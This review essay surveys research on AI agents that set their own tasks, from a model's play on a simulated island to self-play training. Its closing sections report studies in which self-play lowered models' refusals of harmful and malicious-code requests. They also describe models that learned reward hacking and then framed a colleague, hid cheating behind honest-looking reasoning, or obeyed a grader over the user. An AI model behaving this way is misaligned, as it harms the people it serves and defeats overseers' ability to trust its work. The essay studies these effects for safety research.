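A small model can choose very dull tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a model with about four billion parameters write and run programs of its own choosing. It made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that recognise perfect or square numbers. People do set these tasks, but mostly for beginners, and the researchers note that they are common in training data. When the model failed to record that it had finished a task, it would set itself the same one again.

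### Thirty hours on an island

A larger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did much more in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave it a body, called Eko, on a small simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received the position of every object as text and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The first message was just "Begin". Whenever Eko stopped, an automatic reply told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the researchers cleared the conversation and put the objects back, but Eko kept its notes.

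Thirteen copies spent thirty hours each on the island. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the highest point, and four stacked ten or more cubes in a single column. One copy spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. Later it set up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them, and it laid out Orion and the Big Dipper on the ground. Another never climbed anything but drew a figure in cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor, and a sailboat to go with it. Some copies also rested. After building a spiral galaxy, one wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge and answered the next few automatic messages with a full stop.

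Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with four signs that scholars have used to recognise play in people and animals.

- Players make up unnecessary rules. One agent put eight cubes around a monument and tried to go all the way round by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- They come back to an activity in new forms. One agent's game of throw-and-catch turned into several kinds of juggling.
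- They pretend. One agent arranged the twelve cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- They pursue goals for their own sake and can let them go. One agent recorded fifty rounds of juggling, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw needs to come down. It had been grabbing the blocks before they left its reach. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

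The researchers do not claim that the agents enjoyed any of this. To compare models, they used a language model to rate episodes for the four signs. Agents running Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as agents running Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, though the scores depend partly on how the rating model identifies play.

### The curious character in the prompt

Each of the original agents had a file that described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. To test whether the prompt explained the range of activities, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range.

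Five agents is a small sample, and the comparison counted kinds of activity without rating how playful they were. These agents still had the original memory files, with instructions to record techniques, tested facts and hypotheses, which is a fairly strong hint to run experiments.

Better evidence comes from other models that did receive the description of a curious character. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did far fewer kinds of things than Claude. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The description was therefore not enough to produce a wide range of activities, and Claude apparently did not need it. The cause could be Claude's training or the coding software, which also differed between models.

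A model might also just be writing what a curious person stranded alone would write. In early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents properly, some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. But writing such notes would not by itself make an agent better at anything, and most of these agents did get better.

### What the agents learned

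The researchers gave each of the thirteen agents four goals it had not been preparing for, with an hour per goal. They gave the same goals to thirteen new agents with empty notes.

| Goal | After thirty hours on the island | With no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five cubes high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
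| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The agents improved without any training. The model's weights never changed, so everything the agents had learned was in their notes, and the researchers could test a piece of knowledge by deleting it. The island has only enough cubes for two five-cube towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more cubes. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had noted that a cube flies much higher if the thrower jumps first. Without that note, it took 19 minutes to get a cube onto the Spire instead of one. Six agents had found this trick, which the designers did not know was possible. A coding model had added it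 without being asked when it wrote the island's program.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the claim. The agent that never climbed had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for getting up obstacles, and it advised its future self not to waste time trying. It did not discover the mistake in thirty hours.

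### How people choose what to practise

The island experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would divide their time the same way. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) studied free choice in 382 people. On each of 250 turns, each person chose one of four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a monster from that family liked. In three families the monster's looks determined the answer, with a rule of different difficulty for each family, and in the fourth the answers were random.

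The researchers tried to predict each person's choices from two numbers:

appeal of a family = *a* × recent success rate + *b* × recent learning progress

Success rate was the share of the person's last 15 guesses about that family that were correct, and learning progress was the change in that share between the earlier and later guesses. For more than 70% of people, a formula with both terms did better than a formula with only one of them.

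That supports the theory behind learning-progress rewards, but people varied widely. The average value of *b* was barely above zero because many people tended to choose families on which they were making less progress. People who weren't told to learn spent a third of their turns on the easiest family. Those told to learn as much as possible spent 37% on the random one, so people can fall into the noise trap too. Of the people who mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong.

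Still, nearly two-thirds of the people who weren't told to learn mastered at least two families.

### Most models brew the same potion again

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests people and language models on the same kind of free choice. The game has six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On every turn, the player picks a potion, chooses the ingredients, and sees whether the flask fills. A random guess at a two-ingredient recipe works one time in twelve. Players take 12 practice turns with assigned potions, then 144 turns with potions they choose, and then a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 human players earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

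Each of five models played 50 games in text form, with a record of all its earlier turns. The researchers measured variety by *entropy*:

variety = −(sum over the six potions of *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of free turns a player spent on a potion. The result is 0 for someone who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for someone who picks all six equally often. The table gives averages.

| Player | Free turns that succeeded | Score in the later test | Picked the same potion as last turn | Variety |
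|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

In a typical game, GPT-5 found one recipe and brewed that potion for nearly all its remaining turns. Its median test score was 17%, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 did much the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, but it kept choosing the first potion on the list and failing to make it. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions more often than people did and learned little.

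Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It repeated itself and chose easy potions about as often as they did, and it sometimes practiced all six potions in rounds, as people do. But it learned every recipe in almost every game, while some people learned nearly all of them and others very few, so a group of students simulated with Gemini would include no weak ones.

Changing the prompt helped little. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step, it succeeded on 99% of its free turns and repeated its last choice on 98% of them, while Gemini began to switch more often than people did. Telling the models that they were undergraduates taking part for course credit had small and inconsistent effects. A later model, GPT-5.4, played in a web browser, as the human players had, and still repeated its last potion 84% of the time, often when the recipe was wrong.

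Molinaro and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in the models that collected full flasks without learning the game. That judgment seems harsh, since nobody had told the models to learn it, and a player who thinks the point is to fill flasks should stick with a recipe that works. But most people tried the other potions, even though they hadn't been told to learn the game either.

### Human activities, less human choices

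Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the island study, where it had ten hours, it showed all four signs of play, though less strongly than Opus 4.7. In the potion study, it hardly explored. So the choice of models can't fully explain the contrast between the two studies.

A model had more help varying what it did on the island than in the potion game, where it had to answer each question with a number or the name of an ingredient. On the island it could plan at length and reread its notes. The agent that drew a figure every session first reviewed a list of what it had already built, then picked a shape that was missing. Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly reset because agents left running for several hours became less active and often got stuck in idle loops. Some of Eko's variety therefore came from its notes and the resets, whereas a person might give up bowling out of boredom.

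The activities came from human culture. Nothing on the island suggested bowling or Orion, and an agent that had never read human writing would be very unlikely to come up with either.

Language models may not choose the activities an ordinary person would. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a list of things in a living room and asked them to invent ways to pass the time. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same task, along with each person's values and thinking style. About 32% of the people's ideas involved relaxing or household activities, compared with 5% of the model's. Mental or artistic activities made up 74% of the model's ideas. When there was another person in the room, 58% of the people's ideas were for more than one player, compared with 24% of the model's.

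Other people then rated the ideas without knowing their source, and found the model's more novel and slightly more fun. Lu and colleagues suspect that training on human approval is partly responsible, since raters reward engaging suggestions over ordinary ones like taking a nap. If so, the model learned to suggest activities people like to read about, which only partly overlap with the ones they choose to do.

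### A model as a judge of interest

OMNI and similar systems rely on a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues warn against assuming that it can. Their own experiment tests what a model chooses to do, and a model that keeps brewing one potion might still correctly predict that a person would find this dull. Ratings of how interesting tasks are give more direct evidence of whether a model can make such predictions.

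For *A Matter of Interest*, Shubhra Mishra and colleagues asked twelve language models and 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting and how difficult they found competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' average interest ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average interest ratings, depending on the model. When the researchers split the people into two groups, each group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average interest about as well as another group of people would.

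The models were worse at reproducing how much people's ratings vary. On any one problem, the two groups' sets of ratings differed by about 9.5 points, while the models' ratings differed from people's by 12 to 22. A filter built on one model could therefore throw out a problem that most people find dull and a few find fascinating. Combining four models reduced the difference to about 9 points, so using several models may be safer than using one.

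Many of the models' interest ratings also seemed to closely follow their difficulty ratings. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in that person's interest ratings, compared with 90% or more for the reasoning models. A filter made from such a model would mostly select problems that looked hard. In self-play of the Absolute Zero kind, where the proposer already gets more reward for harder puzzles, the filter would add very little information about what people find interesting.

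This evidence fits OMNI's design fairly well, because OMNI doesn't rely on the language model to determine when to move on to another task. OMNI-EPIC relies on its language model more, using it to generate new tasks as well as to filter them.

Either kind of system will mostly have to judge tasks written by a machine, and the ratings were much less reliable for those tasks. On problems written by language models, the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings. This explains about 11% of the variation, and with so few problems the correlation could be due to chance. OMNI already suggests retraining the filter on new human judgements, and this result is a reason to collect them on the machine's own tasks.

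## Can self-set tasks keep improving a system without human problems to steer by?

People can't rate every task a machine invents, so it matters how well self-set training works without them. Absolute Zero improved a model without using any human-written problems. Over longer runs, though, self-play often stops improving the model or makes it worse, and several teams have investigated why.

### Going round in circles

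R-Zero is a self-play method in which the proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language. No program can mark the answers, so the solver answers each question several times and training treats the most common answer as correct. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on a model with four billion connections. Its average score on seven sets of human mathematics problems rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A model twice the size lost only part of its gain.

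R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing similarly worded questions in the same batch. The penalty ignores earlier rounds and misses questions that differ only in wording. For example, a question about chickens and rabbits can need the same equations as one about cars and wheels. The penalties kept shrinking, which made the questions look increasingly varied, but Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with old ones and found that the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

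They address this by translating each question into a short program that omits story details such as chickens or cars, and penalising programs that resemble any from earlier rounds. The model's score then kept rising without human problems to steer it, reaching 52.6 after five rounds. But more than half of the new questions were still repeats, and the solver trained for only 75 steps over the five rounds. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes another self-training method that made nearly all its gains in the first three rounds.

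### Seven ways to run the loop

Repetition wastes training, but invalid tasks can destroy abilities the model already has. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied three factors in an experiment where a small model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print.

- **The filter.** With the filter on, a task entered training only if its program ran and printed the same thing twice. With it off, any readable task got in.
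- **The solver's reward.** This depended either on the program's real output or on agreement. The solver gave 16 answers to each task, and under the agreement rule an answer shared by 12 of them earned 12/16.
- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often. The correct answer was either the real output or whatever output the proposer had claimed.

They ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a toy language whose programs always return a single whole number. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

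| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
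| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, a model whose rewards never used a correct answer did almost as well in Python as one graded against real outputs. Every Python run without the filter performed far worse at the end than at the start, regardless of the reward.

A solver rewarded for agreement can get full marks by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. This is easiest on ambiguous tasks, so bad tasks end up with higher rewards than good ones. Without the filter, a solver marked on real outputs also fails, because the training pool fills with questions that have no fixed answer. These come from Python programs that print the items of a set in a different order each time they run. The toy language can't produce such questions, so solvers marked on real outputs there stayed near their starting level even without a filter.

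A filter that lets some failed tasks through can do damage that is hard to notice. When Pu and colleagues let in 5% of the failed tasks, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test score hardly changed. The test score was still 65% when they let in 20%, but only 0.4% when they let in 40%. Even at 40%, the average over a wider mix of tests looked normal.

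Absolute Zero has such a filter, so these collapses don't count against its results. The filter needs no human problems, because it checks only that a task has a definite answer. But it can't ensure a steady supply of new, usable tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were usable, and most of the rest were too easy or too hard for the solver. In the best Python run, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

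### New abilities or steadier ones

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it never could before, or that it more reliably solves ones it used to get right occasionally. To tell these apart, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave models many tries at each problem. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

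1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises that chance to 50% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 25% on average and the original solves 2%. With 200 tries per problem, the trained model still solves only the first, while the original has a 98% chance of solving each.

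Chae and colleagues tested two small Absolute Zero models, with three and seven billion parameters, against the same models before self-play training, using programming and competition mathematics problems. The self-taught models did better when given a few tries at each problem, while the originals did better with many, though the second difference could be chance. So self-play made these models more reliable, but there was no sign that it let them solve anything the originals couldn't.

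The researchers also argue mathematically that this kind of training can't produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so this limit may matter little. In practice, the model still has to find a solution once before training can reward it, and easier exercises help only if they teach what the model needs to find it. Difficulty alone may be a poor guide to which exercises do this. When Chae and colleagues changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a 50% success rate, final accuracy fell by 2%.

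### Steering by 32 human problems

Two equally hard tasks can teach a system different things, so *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that should help with a chosen set of human problems. It uses the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each connection in the network would affect the network's error on a problem. These numbers determine which way training adjusts each connection.

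The method computes the gradient *g* for a new task and the average gradient *r* for 32 human mathematics problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

reward = (*g* · *r*) ÷ (length of *g* × length of *r*)

The reward is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a network with only two connections and *r* = (1, 2), a task with *g* = (2, 4) would earn 1 and a task with *g* = (2, −1) would earn 0. A positive reward means a small training step on the task should also make the model slightly better at the human problems. The reward therefore estimates learning progress without training on each task and retesting the model.

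The proposer never sees the 32 problems, and the solver never practises on them. The practice tasks are still coding puzzles, as in Absolute Zero. Only puzzles that the solver gets right some of the time can earn the new reward. The table gives average scores over the last quarter of training.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| (before self-play) | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 |
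| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Direction of the gradient | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Steering by the human problems scored 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than the difficulty reward. In mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than giving the proposer no reward at all. The no-reward baseline had only one run, compared with three for each rewarded method, but the result is consistent with the doubts about using difficulty as a reward.

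The gains are modest. The method's mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, so its lead in mathematics is less certain than its lead in coding. The gradients also take a third more computing. With processor time held equal at 69 hours, the lead was about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

The researchers also tried the reward in theorem proving. The proposer started from a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference was the gradient of that proof. This time the proposer could see the theorem, and it learned to propose it again, often with only the names changed. A copy has almost the same gradient as the original. After 75 rounds, 96% of the proposals eligible for a reward were near-copies.

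Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original cut copying to below 0.5%. The corrected method solved 2,031 target theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. This lead is tiny and comes from one run of each method, but the corrected method reached 2,010 with 40% less processor time. A designer who uses human problems as a reference should therefore hide them from the proposer or penalise copying.

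### Easier steps towards unsolved theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, built a system that makes up smaller exercises while working on harder problems, much as Gowers did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Its targets are 3,323 theorems, most of them translated from school and university mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each target the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but easier theorem. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores how relevant the new theorem is and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is:

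reward = (1 − solver's success rate) × Guide's score

A theorem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.8, gets a reward of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A messy theorem of the same difficulty, with a score of 0.1, gets 0.075. The reward is zero for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% in each batch.

After about 200 rounds, a model with seven billion connections had proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion could prove in four tries each. The small model had far more tries, so comparing it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is more informative. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the new system's eventual success rate would be 7% higher than that of ordinary training. The new system also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training had failed to solve in four million attempts,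 though it used eight million. It also beat repeated sampling from the original model. These results are better evidence than those of Chae and colleagues that self-play can do more than make existing abilities reliable.

The researchers then removed parts of the system. Without the Guide, the proposer began writing theorems with long conclusions made of statements joined by "or". These made up more than 80% of its theorems but fewer than 10% of the targets. The solver could prove many more of them, but they helped it less with the targets, and the projected success rate fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. When the researchers also hid the unsolved targets from the proposer, the system did no better than ordinary training. So the human targets seem to have mattered more than the Guide. When the proposer could see the targets but did not learn, it ran out of useful exercises as the solver improved.

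People also contributed to the Guide. The researchers read theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws, and instructed the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with such flaws.

### Looser ways to steer

Ordinary human writing can serve as an anchor in place of a set of problems with answers. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model called the proposer writes entire practice environments as programs, such as a word game with rules and scoring, and a hint for each. Its reward is the solver's score with the hint minus the solver's score without it, so it gets no reward for a game that is impossible even with the hint or trivial without it. The largest model, with 30 billion connections, scored 5.3 points higher on eight human benchmarks than the best rival trained in a fixed set of environments. Liu and colleagues found it critical to show the proposer documents from a large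 collection of text.

Human examples can also widen the range of tasks a model proposes. Yu and colleagues asked models for 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds the answers contained. Without examples, the two most varied models they highlight produced about 11 and 12 kinds. Drawing on a human-written set of 175 examples raised the figure to 29, more than the 20 kinds in the set. This suggests that a model can start from human problems without being confined to them.

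The best recent result in favor of doing without human problems comes from *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which small models learned to use software tools, such as a flight-booking service, through tasks they wrote themselves. A model with 1.5 billion connections averaged 47.8 on five benchmarks, against 46.1 for the best of four versions trained on existing datasets. *Tool-R0* describes those four versions as fine-tuned on examples, so some of the difference may come from the training method. People also specified the subject areas for the self-set tasks. The smaller models peaked at around the third round, but one with three billion connections was still improving after five.

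Developers can also train a system on human problems first and self-set ones later. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2026) describes a theorem prover that starts generating harder problems for itself when its progress on human problems levels off.

### Marking everyone on a human exam

Nearly all these scores come from tests that people made. A student who practises on past papers will probably do better in the exam than one who follows her own interests, but the exam can't show which student learned more. CompassPlay used problems from a mathematics collection called MATH to steer its practice, and one of its tests came from the same collection. Bailey and colleagues measured success by the same theorems that guided the practice. Their results show that steering by human problems helps a system get better at solving them, which is useful to know but unsurprising.

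The bias makes the successes of unanchored systems more impressive, since Absolute Zero improved at problems nobody had steered it towards. It also makes some failures harder to judge. Bailey and colleagues found the long "or" theorems useless for their targets, but did not check whether the solver had improved at anything else. But a system that keeps repeating itself or can't find usable tasks is failing regardless of which problems people care about.

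A fair test wouldn't favour either side. One possibility is to test systems on problems they invented. Li and colleagues did a little of this by saving 200 questions from each round. The original model solved 39% of the fifth round's questions, and that round's solver got 50.5%. Two rival systems could also swap problems, but each might write puzzles that only it could solve, such as messages in a code only it had the key to. To guard against this, researchers could train a fresh model on each system's problems, test it on the other system's, and see which set helped more.

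Counting solved problems would not be enough to show that a system keeps improving. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, linked when provers find them about equally hard. They prove that the number of theorems a self-play system can prove grows exponentially if the network is well enough connected and training generalises as they assume. However, those theorems could all be increasingly complicated sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of those the system can prove. If two systems can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are closer together may score much lower because its theorems share more neighbours. This measure can be computed without a human-written exam, but only with a reliable way to find a theorem's neighbours.

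The starting point also matters, because a language model has absorbed human interests before it writes its first task. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, avoided this by starting both the proposer and the learner with random connections. The proposer writes programs in a tiny language that can express any computation, and the learner predicts their output one byte at a time. As in CompassPlay, the proposer's reward depends on the direction of the gradient, but here that direction is compared with the learner's own progress since the halfway point of its training so far. Random noise should earn little reward because it doesn't push the connections in any consistent direction.

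The learner never trained on natural data, though the researchers chose some training settings by how well it predicted web text and DNA. With more computing power, it got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and melodies, and it improved faster than a learner given randomly chosen programs. This is the clearest sign so far that self-set tasks can keep improving a system without human problems to guide it, although predicting bytes is very different from proving theorems.

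In a stricter test, researchers would choose those settings without such data, train a second system with the same amount of computing and a human reference, and repeat both runs several times. The runs would have to be long, since R-Zero was still improving in its third round.

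## What each kind of training does to safety and to learned goals

Teams that train a model on self-set tasks usually test whether it has become more capable, but few test whether it has also become more willing to help with a crime. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the second kind of test on several systems, including the Absolute Zero models, which learned from coding puzzles they wrote for themselves.

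### Fewer refusals after self-play

The researchers sent the same harmful requests to four Absolute Zero models and the four Qwen models they were trained from. The requests came from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). The table gives the share of safe answers before and after self-play. Its last column gives the share of 160 malicious-code requests from the RedCode-Gen test that the coding models refused.

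| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion connections | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

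Every model scored lower on every safety test. Some of the drops could be chance. For example, the smaller general model gave eight fewer safe answers out of 300 on HEx-PHI. The drops of six to nine points on SALAD-Bench are too large for that, given how many requests it contains.

The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before self-play and only one afterwards. But a reply counted as a refusal only if the model declined and wrote no code, so a reply with useless code did not count. After so much practice on programs, the model may simply have got used to answering every request with a program.

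To track the change over time, Shao and colleagues repeated the self-play on two of the smaller models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers gradually fell, although the puzzles contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the smaller general model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%. The researchers call this only a partial repair, but it recovered 13 of the 18 safe answers the model had lost, and the remaining difference of five answers in 400 could be chance.

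SEAgent, a computer-using agent, also became less safe after training. Part of the system sets the agent increasingly difficult exercises based on what it can already do. On a set of 140 risky tasks, the rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, and for phishing websites from 18% to 71%. Part of the rise may be due to skill, since an agent that gets better at using a computer will also finish more of the harmful things it attempts. But GPT-4o, which judged what the agent was trying to do, also found more unsafe intentions in most kinds of task. For example, before training, the agent refused a user's request to put a horrific picture into a normal video to startle people on social media, but afterwards it complied.

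Zhao and colleagues themselves noticed a warning sign in the version they trained from Llama-3.1-8B, which occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought" that they nicknamed the "uh-oh moment". In the example they print, the model writes about outsmarting machines and people while inventing a puzzle. The proposer gets the highest reward for puzzles that the solver nearly always gets wrong, so talk of outsmarting someone is close to what it is rewarded for. One chosen example can't show how often this happens or whether self-play caused it. To find out, someone would have to compare how often such passages appear in this model, in the same model before self-play, and in a copy trained on human problems.

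### Would human problems have done the same?

Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier version, but not with a copy trained for equally long on human-chosen problems. The decline may therefore have nothing to do with who set the tasks, since any further training might have caused it.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless instructions could make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests more often.

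Shao's study includes two cases in which people chose the tasks. In one, an agent built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 real software problems over three rounds and kept notes on what had succeeded. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the requests for malicious code, compared with 99.4% without them. In the other, a program rearranged the steps by which a model answered human-written coding exercises and kept whichever arrangement scored best. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement wrote three answers and tended to choose the more detailed one, which is harmful when the request is for malware. Neither case changed the model's weights, so they can't replace the missing comparison, but they show that refusals can fall sharply without any self-set tasks.

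One possible cause would apply to both kinds of task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers how often each action earns a reward in each situation. Among people, the answer depends on the situation. A chemist's assistant who supplies a recipe for soap gets thanks, and one who supplies a recipe for nerve gas should not. But in a practice environment where a program checks only whether the agent completed the task, the rule is much simpler:

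reward frequency for completing the task = 1, whatever the situation

A model that practises on Absolute Zero's puzzles never encounters a request it should refuse, and the same is true of nearly all human-written problems in mathematics and programming.

The starting model may matter too. Absolute Zero began with base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, so they had probably learned most of their refusals from text. A model with thorough safety training might keep its refusals for longer, but it would also have more refusals that further training could erode. Shao and colleagues found a decline in one such model, an assistant version of Llama that other researchers had trained on planning tasks from AgentGen, a system that generates its own practice environments.

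### Cheating on problems that people chose

Some of the most worrying evidence about learned goals comes from human-chosen tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's real coding environments also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. The models had already learned about the available cheats, either from the prompt or from training on invented documents.

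Anthropic's models and environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained models on programming contest problems and left three loopholes in the marking, then trained copies in exactly the same way with the loopholes closed. This comparison isolates the effect of faulty marking, but it doesn't test the effect of where tasks come from, because people wrote the problems in both cases.

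The table gives results for the Olmo models, which had learned about the cheats only from documents. The overall figure is the average of six tests, including one that measures whether a model will frame a colleague.

| Model and run | Misaligned overall | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

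In the worst run, nearly 11 of the 12.8 points came from the colleague test, so the misbehaviour had not spread very widely. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because the copies that couldn't cheat had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. That drift is weak evidence that practice on human-chosen coding problems can weaken good behaviour even when the marking is sound.

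The result also varied between models. Two OpenAI models never learned to cheat from the documents alone. The larger one did learn to cheat when the prompt also described the cheats, and its misalignment went down. Training on the documents raised misalignment in two of the four models tested, before any reinforcement learning began.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, a remedy in which the training prompt tells the model that it may exploit the loopholes, so cheating no longer means defying instructions. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy that can still leave a model with bad habits elsewhere. It also may not work for every model. A reader of Golechha and colleagues pointed out that the paper's "please hack" prompt led to the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with MacDiarmid and colleagues' result, though the error bars were wide.

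Keeping a model close to its starting point may also have a drawback. Golechha and colleagues used a penalty for departing from the original model, much like the one that kept the Diplomacy agents close to human play. With a high penalty, the larger Olmo model more often wrote an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated, so anyone who relied on its written reasoning would have missed the cheating.

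### Pleasing the grader

A model can also learn to follow its grader without cheating. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's o3, a version from late in training broke its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers ran similar comparisons on 14 coding tests, using trivial preferences such as whether to write double quotation marks. As o3's training went on, it increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, how the model chose between them changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

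Sometimes the model stated this explicitly. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should disregard the user and satisfy the grader.

Training a model to hack its rewards seems to make its behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's behaviour shifted when they reversed that belief. The shift was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to hack its rewards.

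More varied levels helped the CoinRun agents, but a wider range of problems may not help here, because satisfying the grader and doing what the developers intended require the same behavior whenever the grader is right.

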